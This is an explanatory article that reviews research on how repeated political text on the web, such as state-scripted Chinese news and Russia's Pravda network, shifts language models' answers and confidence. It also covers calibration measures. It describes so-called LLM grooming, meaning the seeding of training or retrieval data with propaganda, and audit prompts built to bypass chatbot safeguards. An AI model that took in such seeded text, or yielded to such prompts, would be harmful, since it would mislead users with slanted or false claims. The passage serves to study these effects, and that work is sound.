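# How repeated political text on the web changes what language models assert and how confident they are

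## How web text becomes a model's answer, and what calibration means

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. Given a question, it computes a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats until the answer is complete. The probabilities depend on billions of numerical weights, which developers set by training the program on text, most of it from web pages. Many of those pages repeat one another, as when hundreds of sites reprint a government news agency's report, a campaign sends one statement to every local paper, or a publisher fills a thousand pages from a single template. Whether this repetition changes what models assert about disputed political matters, and how confidently, depends on how repeated text affects training and on how a model's confidence is defined.

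### What training does with a repeated page

In pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, the program processes a stretch of real text and computes a probability for the token that actually follows. An optimization procedure then adjusts the weights to raise this probability. *Diversity or Precision?* (2025) shows mathematically that the adjustment explicitly raises only the probability of the token that occurs in the text, and that the probabilities of the alternatives fall only because all the probabilities must add up to one. The procedure does not check whether the text is true, so it treats a page that reports a treaty wrongly the same as one that reports it correctly.

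For a whole collection of documents, *The Stepwise Informativeness Assumption* (2026) gives the quantity that training minimizes, the cross-entropy loss, in its standard form:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{i=1}^{N} \sum_{k=1}^{K_i} \log p\left(x_k^{(i)} \mid x_{<k}^{(i)}\right)$$

Here *i* runs over the documents and *k* over the tokens in each. The sum counts every copy of a page separately, so a page that occurs ten times contributes ten identical terms and changes the weights about ten times as much as a page that occurs once. The ratio is approximate because the effect of each copy shrinks as the predicted probability nears one, so a tenth copy of a sentence that the model already predicts almost perfectly changes little.

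The loss is lowest when the model's predicted probabilities match how often each continuation occurs in the training text. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) therefore treats pretraining as density estimation. The base model, meaning the model before any later training, approximates the distribution of its training text and can reproduce the errors in it. The paper's analysis also shows how repetition helps. A model cannot infer a birthday from a pattern. If 20 per cent of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, one should expect a base model to give false answers to at least 20 per cent of birthday questions. Models seldom get Einstein's birthday wrong, because it appears on many pages. They learn isolated facts largely through repetition, and they can learn a much-copied falsehood in the same way.

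### From the crawl to the answer

A text can appear more or fewer times in training than on the web, because developers select which documents to use and how often to repeat them. *A Survey on Data Selection for Language Models* (Albalak, Elazar and colleagues, 2024) describes data selection as a function that assigns each document a whole number. Zero drops the document, one keeps it, and any higher number repeats it. Few developers disclose these choices, but the Allen Institute for AI does. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents every stage of the institute's open model.

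The developers began with 252.6 billion documents from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. They filtered out spam, adult content, garbled text, documents of unusual length and languages other than English, which left about 38.8 billion. Removing exact copies, near-duplicates and recurring passages reduced this to 9.7 billion. They then used classifiers to sort the remaining documents into 24 topics, including politics, and 20 tiers of quality. They used experiments with small models to decide how much of each topic to include, and the resulting mixture has a much larger share of science and software than the web does. Finally, they reintroduced some repetition based on quality. In their example curve, they drop the lowest-scoring 40 per cent of pages and include the top 5 per cent seven times.

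A press release on a thousand websites might therefore enter such a training set once, several times or never. Much depends on the quality score, which measures how closely a text resembles the question-and-answer and chat material that the developers picked as good examples, not whether its claims are true.

The final pretraining mixture held 5.93 trillion tokens, 76 per cent of them from web pages. Two shorter stages followed, one on 100 billion tokens rich in mathematics, code and question answering, the other on long documents. Post-training then turned the text predictor into an assistant through supervised fine-tuning on example answers, preference tuning on pairs of better and worse answers, and reinforcement learning, which rewards answers that score well. Post-training can undo part of what a model learned from the web. Kalai and colleagues note that it reduces the repetition of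 common misconceptions and conspiracy theories.

Web text can affect an answer through training, which changes the model's weights, or through retrieval, which happens only when a user asks something. In retrieval, the assistant issues a search query, and the surrounding software fetches pages and adds them to the model's input beside the question. The model then generates its answer from that input, without any change to its weights. Ettinger and colleagues trained one version of Olmo 3 to call outside tools to find information in this way. Retrieval can pick up new text much sooner than training. Olmo 3's web crawl stops at 31 December 2024, so it missed pages published the following spring, whereas a search engine can return a new page within hours. Influence through training can last longer, because a page that disappears from search results no longer affects the next retrieved answer,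 but any effect it had on the weights remains until someone trains the model again.

### Calibration

Calibration is the agreement between a model's confidence and how often it is right. When a calibrated weather forecaster gives a 70 per cent chance of rain, it rains on about 70 per cent of those days. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, stress that calibration is a property of a population of answers and is separate from accuracy. A model that gives every answer a confidence of 0.7 and is right seven times in ten is perfectly calibrated, though its confidence scores can't show which answers are wrong.

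The most common summary is expected calibration error (ECE). Researchers sort *N* answers into *M* bins by confidence, take the gap in each bin between mean confidence and the share of right answers, and average the gaps, weighting each by the size of its bin:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Suppose a model answers 100 questions and its confidence falls into three bins.

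| Confidence bin | Answers | Mean confidence | Right answers | Accuracy | Gap | Gap × share of answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9–1.0 | 50 | 0.95 | 40 | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.075 |
| 0.7–0.8 | 30 | 0.75 | 21 | 0.70 | 0.05 | 0.015 |
| 0.5–0.6 | 20 | 0.55 | 13 | 0.65 | 0.10 | 0.020 |

The last column adds up to an ECE of 0.11, so confidence differs from accuracy by 11 percentage points on average. ECE counts the underconfidence in the bottom row the same as overconfidence. Subtracting accuracy from mean confidence shows the overall direction. Here, 0.81 minus 0.74 is 0.07, so the model is overconfident overall.

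ECE has known weaknesses, one of which is that the result depends on the choice of bins. Another is that if the same model had attached 0.74 to all 100 answers, its ECE would be zero, even though that number wouldn't help a reader spot the 26 wrong ones. Many studies therefore add the Brier score, the mean squared difference between confidence and outcome (one for right, zero for wrong), which improves when a model's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones.

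A more basic limit is that both measures need an answer key, which some political questions don't have. A model's calibration can be scored on which army holds a town, but not on whether the army ought to be there.

### Three ways to read a model's confidence

The most direct measure of a model's confidence is token probability, the probability it assigned to the words of its own answer. Companies often withhold these probabilities. They also depend on how likely the model is to use a particular phrasing, not only on its confidence in the claim, because "Paris" and "It's Paris" mean the same thing but split the probability between them.

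Measuring confidence by agreement between repeated samples avoids the problem of phrasing. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) sampled 50 answers to each question, grouped them by meaning and used the largest group's share as the confidence. If 35 of the 50 answers mean "Paris", the confidence is 0.7.

Researchers can also measure a model's confidence by asking the model to state it. In *ConfidenceBench*, ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) had 15 commercial models answer 200 multiple-choice questions and state a probability with each answer. Five of the models had worse Brier scores than a guesser who picks at random and always states 25 per cent. The paper's headline finding, that the most accurate model was not the best calibrated, is less well supported, because those two models both score 0.103 to three decimals.

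Stated confidence and agreement among repeated answers often give different readings, and neither is reliably better calibrated. Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Just Ask for Calibration*, found that on trivia questions GPT-3.5's stated confidence had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.068, roughly half the 0.140 for agreement among ten samples. Wu, Jiang and Aragam (2026), in *Is This Your Final Answer?*, averaged over 16 models and found agreement better calibrated on four of six benchmarks. On SimpleQA, a set of hard factual questions, the ECE was 0.393 for agreement and 0.778 for stated confidence. Even 0.393 is poor. A model can give the same wrong answer every time, in which case agreement is total even though the answer is wrong.

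Base models tend to be well calibrated, but post-training can make them overconfident. Nakkiran and colleagues suggest that base models are well calibrated because pretraining tends to find easy corrections that lower the training loss. For example, if answers with 70 per cent confidence were right only 60 per cent of the time, lowering that confidence slightly would reduce the loss. Later stages of training often have other objectives. In *The Alignment Paradox*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) compared five base models with their post-trained versions on 22,267 factual questions, using token probability to measure confidence. For one of them, Mistral-Nemo-12B, expected calibration error rose from 0.017 to 0.264 after post-training, and the number of wrong answers with a confidence of at least 0.95 rose from 56 to 560. Across the post-trained models, 68 per cent of these confident errors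 came back unchanged when the researchers sampled again. The chat format accounts for only part of the increase. In three model pairs that the team also tested without it, the post-trained versions still made 4 to 14 times as many confident errors as the base models.

The damage to calibration seems to come from particular training objectives more than from post-training as such. In *Know When You're Wrong* (2026), further supervised fine-tuning brought a small Qwen model to an average ECE of 0.034, while further reinforcement learning left it at 0.135. Measuring how repeated text affects confidence therefore requires holding post-training fixed, or its effects will hide those of the repetition.

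The pretraining loss calibrates a model to its training text. On trivia, the text mostly agrees with the facts, so a model calibrated to the text also looks calibrated to the world. The text and the facts could differ on an event if the training data contains many copies of one side's account. A base model could then fit its training text very well and still be confidently wrong about the event.

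### False, overconfident or slanted

Discussions of propaganda often confuse three outcomes, which an invented case can help separate. The town of Ostrel lies on the border between Marenia and Tolvia. Marenian troops entered it on 3 May and now hold it. Hospital records list forty dead civilians. Nobody has established which side fired first. Marenia's news agency reports that the army has liberated Ostrel, that Tolvian forces fired first, and that no civilian died. Several hundred websites copy the report.

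Suppose that a model, asked about casualties, now answers that no civilian died. That is a false statement, and the hospital records refute it.

When asked who fired first, the model names Tolvia and puts its confidence at 97 per cent. The answer may be right, but that confidence is too high given how little anyone knows. The error can be measured only over many questions of the same kind. If answers given at 97 per cent confidence are right 60 per cent of the time, confidence exceeds accuracy by 37 percentage points. A model might also be underconfident, for example by giving the correct death toll but describing it as an allegation.

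When asked what happened on 3 May, the model answers that Marenian forces "liberated" Ostrel. Before training on the copies, it would have written "captured". Both versions give the same army, date and present control of the town, but they differ in framing, the choice of words, emphasis and assumptions with which an answer presents an event. Here the verb implies a judgement about whose town it was. A fact-checker who looked only at the army, date and present control would pass both sentences, but a rater scoring favourability, how positive an answer is towards a government or leader, would score them differently.

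Each outcome can occur without the others, so each needs its own measure. A rise in favourability towards Marenia doesn't prove that the model has learned a falsehood. ECE doesn't detect a preference between two verbs when both answers count as correct. Token probabilities do show that preference, but it can be mistaken for uncertainty about the facts. A model that gives "liberated" a probability of 0.9 and "captured" 0.1 strongly prefers one word, but this isn't evidence that it is unsure who holds the town.

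There are two competing explanations for how the agency's report would get into such answers. The training-data explanation, proposed in *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026), is that governments that control their media shape the text models learn from, and therefore the models' later answers. The search explanation is that models repeat the report because they retrieve it when answering, especially when a shortage of reliable pages on the question (a data void) leaves little else to find.

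## The case that state-coordinated text already shapes model answers

Waight and colleagues argue that governments influence even language models they neither own nor regulate, because developers abroad train on web text that state-controlled media have shaped. Nobody has to intend this result, since the government may care only about its own citizens and the developer may not know where the text came from. Public concern about political influence on chatbots has centred on the companies that own them and the governments that regulate them. When the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, for example, news reports stressed how closely its answers followed Beijing's positions.

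State coordination of media adds pages that carry the state's wording, and censorship removes pages that contradict it. Paywalls widen the imbalance, because state outlets often leave their articles free to read while many independent publishers charge for theirs. Waight and colleagues expect the influence to be strongest when an institution produces a large amount of text, phrases its key ideas consistently, and publishes in a language that is scarce in training data and spoken mostly in one country. A company, an interest group or a religious denomination could exert similar influence.

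Their paper, which *Nature* published in May 2026, supports the argument with six studies. Five concern China, and the sixth compares 37 other countries.

### State wording in an open training set

In study 1, the team looked for state-coordinated media in CulturaX, a public training set drawn from Common Crawl and already deduplicated. State-coordinated media is news text that a government scripts or selects, whichever outlet prints it. The team compared the 189 million Chinese documents in CulturaX with two collections of such text: 530,694 articles from party and commercial newspapers that earlier research had linked to central government scripts, and 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping's political doctrine.

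The comparison counted how often each sequence of five words occurs in two documents, *a* and *b*, and computed the cosine similarity of the counts:

$$\text{sim}(a,b)=\frac{\sum_s a_s b_s}{\sqrt{\sum_s a_s^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_s b_s^2}}$$

Here *s* runs over the five-word sequences. If two documents each contain 100 different sequences and share 20 of them, they score 0.2, the threshold for a match. The threshold is low because a web page often surrounds an article with advertisements and other stories. An article scores only 0.2 against a page that contains all of it but is 25 times as long. Two research assistants checked a sample of pairs that scored between 0.2 and 0.3. One judged that in 85.6 per cent of the pairs, one document had copied the other or both had copied a common source. The other put the share at 94.8 per cent.

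The search matched 3.1 million documents, or 1.64 per cent of the Chinese part of CulturaX. Among documents that mention political leaders or institutions, between 3.28 and 23.98 per cent matched, depending on the keyword. Documents about football and the weather matched at close to the overall rate. Only 12 per cent of the matches came from a known government or news domain, though the team's list of such domains is probably incomplete. The ten domains with the most matches include those of a biotechnology company, a machinery maker and a site for reading novels.

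Most of the matched pages share passages with a scripted article rather than reprinting it, sometimes because a page combines several stories and sometimes because Chinese officials and journalists describe party meetings in standard phrases. Waight and colleagues think the spread of this standard language accounts for more of the matches than the direct collection of newspapers that must carry the scripts. Study 1 therefore shows that the state's wording is common in political text, including text that no state outlet published. Removing every government and news site from CulturaX would leave most of that wording in place.

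*State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs*, a summary for general readers in Good Authority, reports that state-produced news is 41 times as common in a typical training set as Chinese Wikipedia. That ratio counts state text wherever it appears but counts Wikipedia only by its web address, so it misses copies of Wikipedia articles on other sites. When the researchers searched for Wikipedia's text the same way they searched for the state's, the ratio was about 12.

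### Phrases that commercial models complete from memory

OpenAI and Anthropic do not publish their training data, so study 2 tested whether their models could reproduce the state's wording. The researchers used lasso regression, a statistical method that keeps only the most informative predictors, to pick 1,000 phrases of 20 words that best distinguished state-coordinated articles from other Chinese web text, and another 1,000 that were most typical of the other text. They then gave each model the first ten words of a phrase and compared its continuation with the real ending. A phrase counted as memorized if the number of character edits needed to turn the continuation into the real ending was less than 40 per cent of the length of the longer of the two.

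Five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus, completed between 3 and almost 10 per cent of the state phrases, at least as high a share as for the general phrases. Completions could differ from the original by up to 40 per cent, so some loose copies counted as memorized. For example, one original phrase ends with countries that hope to keep "their own independence", while a completion that counted has them keeping their own distinctive culture. When the limit was 20 per cent, about half of the memorized phrases still qualified.

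A model might also complete a phrase it had never seen if the language allowed only one natural ending. The team tested this by collecting the different endings that followed each opening in a sample of 9.5 million CulturaX documents. Only one ending occurred for 44 per cent of the general phrases, compared with 6.5 per cent of the state phrases. The state phrases were harder to guess, so prior exposure better explains why a model could complete them.

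Waight and colleagues suggest that models memorize the state phrases because coordination repeats them so often, but their own counts complicate this explanation. In the same sample, the openings of general phrases occurred a median of 3,469 times, and those of state phrases only 89 times. Many of the general phrases are website boilerplate, such as a notice that reprinting an article doesn't imply agreement with it. If the number of copies in CulturaX determined what commercial models memorize, the models would complete the boilerplate far more often than the state phrases. The companies may have filtered out boilerplate, or their training sets may contain more copies of state text than CulturaX does, but study 2 can't establish either.

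### Further training on scripted news

A model can complete a government's phrases without adopting its views. To test whether training on state text changes answers, study 3 used Llama 2 13B, a model whose weights its developer, Meta, has released. It had seen very little Chinese in training and probably almost no Chinese state-coordinated media. The researchers gave separate copies of the model continued pretraining on one of three collections:

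- news articles that followed a government script;
- other articles from state-controlled newspapers, matched to the scripted ones by broad topic, year and length;
- general Chinese web pages from CulturaX, matched by length, from which the team had removed anything resembling state-coordinated text.

Each copy trained on 64,000 examples, and the team saved a version after every 6,400. To save computing power, they trained a small set of added weights instead of the whole model. They then gave every saved version, and a base model that had received no Chinese text, the same short post-training on 6,706 mostly English instructions. For each of 144 Chinese-language prompts about China, GPT-4o picked whichever answer was more favourable to the country, the saved version's or the base model's.

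After 6,400 scripted examples, the further-trained model gave the more favourable answer almost 80 per cent of the time, where 50 per cent would mean no difference. Each example held at most 512 tokens, so this shift took no more than 3.3 million tokens. The other state news and the general web text also raised favourability, but by less. Rating each answer on its own gave the same ranking.

The 80 per cent figure is the share of prompts on which the answer became more favourable, whether it shifted slightly or reversed. The answers to two of the questions show that some reversed.

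| Continued pretraining | "Is China an autocracy?" | "Are Chinese local elections fair and just?" |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | Yes, power lies with the central government | To a certain extent |
| Scripted news | No, China is a democratic country | Yes, and the government severely punishes misconduct |
| Other state-controlled news | No, the political system is a hybrid | Yes, but the government may influence the results |
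| General Chinese web text | Yes, under Communist Party leadership | Yes, in a multi-party system with free voting |

This experiment is the paper's most direct evidence for the training-data explanation because it changed only the model's training text, and no search engine supplied the answers. The researchers repeated the experiment with a later model, Llama 3.1 8B, and reached the same conclusions, so the effect wasn't limited to Llama 2.

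General Chinese text made the model more favourable to China, even though the researchers had removed recognizable state wording from it. People may write more warmly about their own country than foreigners do, even without state propaganda. Censorship could also explain the result, because it shapes what ordinary Chinese websites publish. Waight and colleagues stress that their measures capture almost none of this indirect state influence. Chinese text written beyond the censors' reach could help to separate the two explanations, but the experiment didn't include any.

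The larger effect of scripted news is better evidence that the state's own text matters, because the other state-controlled articles came from the same kinds of newspapers and the same years. But the articles were matched on topics as broad as "business and finance", so two matched articles could differ widely in content. Scripted articles may simply praise the leadership more often, which could explain the larger effect.

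Continued pretraining also exaggerates the effect compared with ordinary pretraining, because what models saw last influences them more. The researchers acknowledge this and present the experiment as showing a plausible mechanism, not as an estimate of what happens inside commercial models. When they translated the post-training instruction examples into Chinese, the scripted news had less effect on Chinese answers. A commercial developer's much longer post-training might reduce the effect further, though the experiment can't show by how much.

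### Source and quantity, but not copies

Study 3 does not isolate the effect of repetition. The researchers removed duplicates from both news collections, then matched the two, dropping 6,034 scripted articles that had no counterpart and leaving 41,517 documents in each collection. They don't state how they removed duplicates or whether the procedure caught near-duplicates as well as exact copies. A single script can lead many newspapers to print nearly the same article, so if near-duplicates survived, the scripted collection probably contained more of them, and part of its larger effect could come from repetition.

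The experiment varied the source of the text and the number of training examples, but not the number of copies of each document. The 64,000 examples outnumber the 41,517 documents, so some documents must have supplied more than one example, either because they were long enough to split or because they were repeated in training. This happened in all three collections. At least three causes could therefore explain the result: the opinions in scripted news, its uniform phrasing, and leftover repetition. Separating them would require training several models on the same articles for the same total amount, showing each article once to one model and ten or a hundred times to others.

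### The same question in two languages

Outside researchers can't alter a commercial model's training data, but they can change the language of a question. In study 3, training on scripted Chinese news affected answers in Chinese more than answers in English. Among the other languages tested, the effect was largest in traditional Chinese, then Japanese, then Korean, all of which share tokens with simplified Chinese. If commercial models have learned from similar text, they should be more favourable to China's government when answering in Chinese. Differences in ownership can't explain a gap between answers in two languages, because the same company and the same weights produce both.

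Study 4 began with a preregistered test in which GPT-3.5 answered questions about leaders, institutions and political systems in Chinese and English. The researchers translated each answer into the other language, so that the nine raters, all fluent in Chinese, could compare both answers in one language without knowing which was the original. On 70 prompts about China, the raters judged the answer to the Chinese prompt more favourable 75.3 per cent of the time, compared with 52.8 per cent on 191 prompts about other countries and their leaders. The 52.8 per cent is an average across prompts that tended to fall into two groups, one where the Chinese answer was more favourable and one where the English answer was.

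The team then used language models as judges to cover more systems and prompts. On questions about China, the Chinese prompt produced the more favourable answer in 68.8 per cent of comparisons for Claude 3 Sonnet, 72.6 for GPT-3.5, 84.0 for GPT-4o and 88.2 for Claude 3 Opus. Several models' answers about Russia and North Korea were also more favourable in Chinese.

Language models can be biased judges, and the risk is greater here because GPT-4o assessed OpenAI's models and Claude 3 Opus assessed Anthropic's. Waight and colleagues had three research assistants label a sample of the pairs, then used those labels to correct the estimates statistically. The estimates changed little. This result and the earlier human ratings make it unlikely that the judges created the gap between Chinese and English.

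Study 5 replaced the researchers' questions with ones people had actually asked, using 822 Chinese prompts from WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations, and 130 from two Chinese question-and-answer sites, all mentioning Xi Jinping or the Communist Party. Every model again answered more favourably in Chinese. The team estimates that only 1.7 per cent of the Chinese conversations in WildChat concern Chinese politics. In a sample of 98 of these, 46 users wanted a text written for them, such as a school essay, and 29 wanted information or an opinion. A slanted essay may spread further than a slanted answer, because the user may hand it in or publish it.

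The gap between languages has several possible causes. The Chinese training text may be more favourable because the state wrote or censored it, or because the people who wrote it sincerely hold those views. Post-training may have included different material in each language. A model may also adapt its answer to the reader it infers from the language, as it might for someone who mentions being Chinese. Study 3 shows that state influence on the training text can produce such a gap, but studies 4 and 5 can't measure how much of the gap it explains.

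### From China to 37 countries

If media control produces the gap, other countries with controlled media should show it too. Study 6 covered 37 countries, such as Vietnam, Poland and Sweden, that are each home to at least 70 per cent of the world's speakers of their national language. This condition excludes languages like Spanish and Arabic, in which many governments and independent publishers produce text. For each country, four models answered about 134 prompts in English and in the national language. The researchers compared the results with each country's score on the World Press Freedom Index, which is published by Reporters Without Borders.

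The lower a country's press freedom, the more often the answer in its own language was more favourable than the answer in English. In countries with the freest press, the two answers were about equally favourable, or the English one was more favourable. The six countries in the lowest category were India, Pakistan, Tajikistan, Turkmenistan, Türkiye and Vietnam, so the pattern isn't confined to one-party states.

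This is a correlation, and countries with little press freedom differ from the others in further ways. Turkmen and Tajik, for example, have far less text online than Swedish or Polish, which could affect both a model's answers and the quality of the translations that the judges read. The researchers excluded languages that GPT-4o translated poorly, and they checked several other explanations:

- To see whether models are simply more positive in some languages, they asked about the United States and China in the same 37 languages. The link with press freedom mostly disappeared, though models were somewhat kinder to China in the languages of less free countries.
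- To see whether the English answers were driving the result, they used Spanish and then Chinese as the language of comparison. The pattern held, except for Claude 3 Sonnet compared with Chinese.
- To see whether it depended on one index, they tried five measures from V-Dem, a research project that rates political institutions, with similar results.

The pattern was much weaker for prompts about individual leaders. Waight and colleagues attribute this to Claude models' tendency to avoid judging politicians. The choice of prompts may also have contributed, because they named both opposition leaders and those in power, and a model that reflected a government's views would not be expected to praise that government's opponents. The statistical correction with human labels applied only to study 4, so the country comparison depends more on judgements made by language models.

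The researchers concede that each of the six studies has other possible explanations, but argue that media control best explains all six together. This is a persuasive case that some influence exists, because each alternative accounts for only part of the evidence. For instance, sincere national pride could explain why general Chinese text raised favourability, but it wouldn't obviously be stronger in countries with less press freedom. The argument is weaker on the size of the influence, because the six studies don't show how much the answers of GPT-4o or Claude would change if their developers removed state-coordinated text from the training data.

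### The 2026 replication

The models in the paper were out of date by the time it appeared, so the team repeated studies 2, 4 and 6, but not the training experiment, on newer ones, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro. Messing (2026), a co-author, reports that every newer model was still more favourable to China's leaders and institutions in Chinese than in English. Across 38 countries, the 37 from study 6 plus China, relative favourability in the national language tended to be higher where press freedom was lower, with a correlation of -0.89. Differences in press freedom statistically account for about 79 per cent of the variation between countries, but the correlation does not show how large that variation is.

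Some changes in method affect the comparison with the older results. In the paper, a refusal went to the judge like any other answer and usually lost. The replication drops a prompt if the model refused it in either language. According to *Cross-National Audit*, a page on the project's website, this removed 33.6 per cent of the prompts for DeepSeek V4 Pro but only 2.5 per cent for GPT-5.5. Models tend to refuse the most sensitive questions, so the remaining prompts may not represent the full set equally well for each model. The replication also used a panel of six judges for most of the newer models, which reduces the risk that one judge's bias shaped the result.

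Messing also reports that newer models memorize state phrases at much higher rates than older ones. This fits earlier research, which found that larger models memorize more, but the size of the increase is uncertain because the test procedure also changed. According to *Memorization Evidence*, another of the project's pages, the team let the newer models write up to 256 tokens instead of 64 and instructed them to continue the text without comment. The scoring now accepts a match anywhere in the output. The team applied that rule to the old answers too, but a longer output offers more places for a match to occur. Comparing state phrases with general phrases within one model is more reliable, and the newer models still completed state phrases at least as often as general ones.

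DeepSeek V4 Pro exposes a limit of comparing languages. It showed only a small gap between Chinese and English, which might look like neutrality. In fact, as *Cross-Model Audit* explains, a model that favours a country in both languages will show little difference between them. The team therefore compared models directly, using a Bradley-Terry model, which estimates a strength *s* for each competitor from the results of many paired contests:

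$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{s_i}{s_i + s_j}$$

Each entry in the ranking is one language model answering in one language, and it wins a comparison when its answer is more favourable to China than the other entry's. DeepSeek V4 Pro ranked first in both languages. It used official expressions such as "whole-process people's democracy" even when answering in English.

The gap between languages can also be reversed. The China Media Project, a research group, asked Alibaba's Qwen model whether negative foreign opinion of China threatens national security. According to Lingua Sinica's *Alibaba's AI Bias Problem*, the Chinese and Danish answers openly discussed how the Chinese state manages opinion, while the English answer kept closer to the leadership's priorities. A single question to one model can't outweigh thousands of comparisons, but it suggests that a developer's choices can override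 the pattern training text would otherwise produce, at least for companies that answer to the government in question.

### More favourable is not the same as less accurate

The six studies measure favourability, so they don't show whether the Chinese or the English answer is more accurate. English text has its own slant, and an answer could become more favourable by dropping an unfair accusation. The answer in study 3 that calls China's electoral system multi-party is plainly wrong, since China is a one-party state. It came from the model trained on general web text, not the one trained on scripted news.

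Loaiza (2025) compared six models' ratings of press freedom around the world with a human benchmark. The models generally rated countries too low, but five of the six rated their home countries higher than this tendency would predict. Without a benchmark, a researcher who compared a model's answers in two languages could mistake a higher, more accurate rating for the effect of propaganda.

Waight and colleagues ran one test with known correct answers, on childhood vaccination. Health ministries publish official schedules in their national languages, and other websites copy them widely. The researchers collected 1,128 recommendations from 59 countries, each giving the age for one dose of one vaccine. They asked GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus, in each country's main language, at what age a child should receive the dose. Consistent with their theory, a model was more likely to give a country's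 own recommendation when few people outside that country spoke its language.

However, the models most often gave the age in the US schedule, doing so between 64.8 and 77.8 per cent of the time. Many countries recommend the same ages as the United States, but even where the official recommendation differed, Claude 3 Opus gave the American age in 50.8 per cent of cases and GPT-4 in 68.8 per cent. A parent who asked in the national language could therefore get a wrong answer for their country without any censorship or propaganda. The large amount of American health information online is a likely reason, although the researchers did not count how often each schedule appears in training data.

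## The case that search results and missing coverage explain repeated propaganda

Some researchers argue that search results account for most of the state propaganda that chatbots repeat. Their argument grew out of a dispute over Pravda, a network of Russian websites.

### The Pravda network and the 33 per cent figure

The dispute began with *A well-funded Moscow-based global ‘news’ network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* (2025) by NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation. NewsGuard describes about 150 sites that only republish material from Russian state media, officials and pro-Kremlin influencers, in dozens of languages. Viginum, a French agency that monitors foreign disinformation, traced the network to an IT company in Russian-occupied Crimea.

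The American Sunlight Project, a US nonprofit, estimated the network's output at 3.6 million articles a year. Hardly anyone reads them, and one of the English-language sites had about 955 visitors a month. In February 2025 the nonprofit warned that the network was probably meant to influence language models rather than human readers, a tactic it named LLM grooming.

NewsGuard's analysts picked 15 false stories that the network had spread and asked ten chatbots about each one in three ways. An "innocent" prompt asked about the claim neutrally. A "leading" prompt assumed the claim was true and asked for details, and a "malign" prompt tried to make the chatbot produce misinformation, sometimes with instructions meant to bypass its safeguards. Of the 450 answers, 33.55 per cent repeated the false story, 48.22 per cent debunked it and 18.22 per cent did neither. Answers that repeated the story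 but urged caution counted as repetitions.

Two thirds of the prompts therefore pushed the chatbot towards the false answer. The report gives no separate rate for the innocent prompts, so the 33 per cent figure doesn't show how often a neutral question would get a false answer.

NewsGuard's report is also unclear about how the stories reached the chatbots. It first accuses the network of infiltrating their "retrieved data", but later describes grooming as saturating their training data. Some press coverage mentioned only training data. Meduza's *Russian disinformation network flooded training data to manipulate Western AI chatbots* (2025) reported that the articles had entered the training data. The audit didn't test this, and one of its examples points to retrieval. Asked whether fighters of Ukraine's Azov battalion had burned an effigy of Donald Trump, a chatbot repeated the story and cited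 a Pravda article dated 20 February 2025. NewsGuard published its findings on 6 March, and two weeks is far too short for a page to pass through a web crawl, filtering, pretraining and post-training.

Retrieval from Pravda can't explain all the repetitions. The chatbots repeated false claims in 151 answers (33.55 per cent), but only 56 answers, including some that debunked the story, linked to a Pravda article containing a false claim, so at least 95 repetitions had no such link. Two of the ten chatbots never cite sources, which accounts for some of these. In other cases the chatbot may have found the story on a site that Pravda copies, learned it in training, or accepted the question's premise.

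### The data-void explanation

Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) argue in *LLMs grooming or data voids?* that chatbots cite Pravda when they have little else to cite. This can happen even if no one has targeted language models. Suppose a user asks whether the Pentagon supervises 13 biological weapons laboratories in Armenia. If only pro-Kremlin sites have written about 13 laboratories, the chatbot retrieves their pages. If the user asks instead whether NATO forces are fighting in Ukraine, the results include many news reports and fact-checks, and the chatbot can reject the claim.

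On 22 April 2025 the team put 13 yes-or-no questions in English to ChatGPT-4o, Copilot, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok-2. Five questions came from NewsGuard's report, three were about well-known claims that major news outlets had debunked, and five repeated details found only in Pravda stories. The researchers asked each chatbot every question four times from Manchester and four times from Bern, which produced 416 answers.

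Only 21 answers, or 5 per cent, supported a false claim. Thirty-four answers, or 8 per cent, linked to Pravda sites, but just four of those used the link to support the claim. Of the other 30, ten described "conflicting reports", ten called the claim unverified, and nine connected it with disinformation outlets or campaigns. Only one identified Pravda itself as a source of disinformation.

The scoring rule probably explains little of the gap between 33 and 5 per cent. Alyukov and colleagues criticise NewsGuard for mixing plain repetition with answers that express doubt. NewsGuard counted the two separately in its 2024 audit, which used stories from another Russian operation. In that audit, 152 of 570 answers repeated a story outright and 29 repeated it with a warning, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. If the 2025 answers had a similar mix, leaving out those with warnings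 would lower the rate from 33 to about 28 per cent.

The wording of the questions probably matters more. NewsGuard asked, "Why did Zelensky ban Truth Social?", which presupposes a ban on Trump's social network that never happened, and six of the ten chatbots repeated the story as fact. Alyukov and colleagues asked whether Zelensky had banned it. Timing may also have contributed, because by late April a search for one of these stories could turn up NewsGuard's own report calling it false. The first audit may therefore have supplied some of the coverage it had shown to be missing. Other researchers cannot repeat the audit to check, because NewsGuard did not publish its full set of prompts.

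The main evidence for data voids is that none of the 34 Pravda links appeared in answers about the three widely covered claims. This fits the theory, but the effective sample is much smaller than the 416 answers. In the appendix by Alyukov and colleagues, five questions produced all the links, and Copilot alone produced 28 of them. On three questions it linked to Pravda all eight times, so asking again added little information. If any five of the 13 questions were equally likely to draw links, whatever their kind, the three about widely covered claims would still draw none about one time in five.

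Pravda links also don't explain most of the false answers, since 17 of the 21 had none. Gemini gave 14 of the 21 and never linked to Pravda. The researchers think it unlikely that the chatbots simply made things up, because the answers contained no invented web addresses and different chatbots supported the same false claims. But chatbots trained on the same web pages might also make the same mistakes, so their agreement doesn't rule out an influence from training.

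### How to tell a data void from a learned claim

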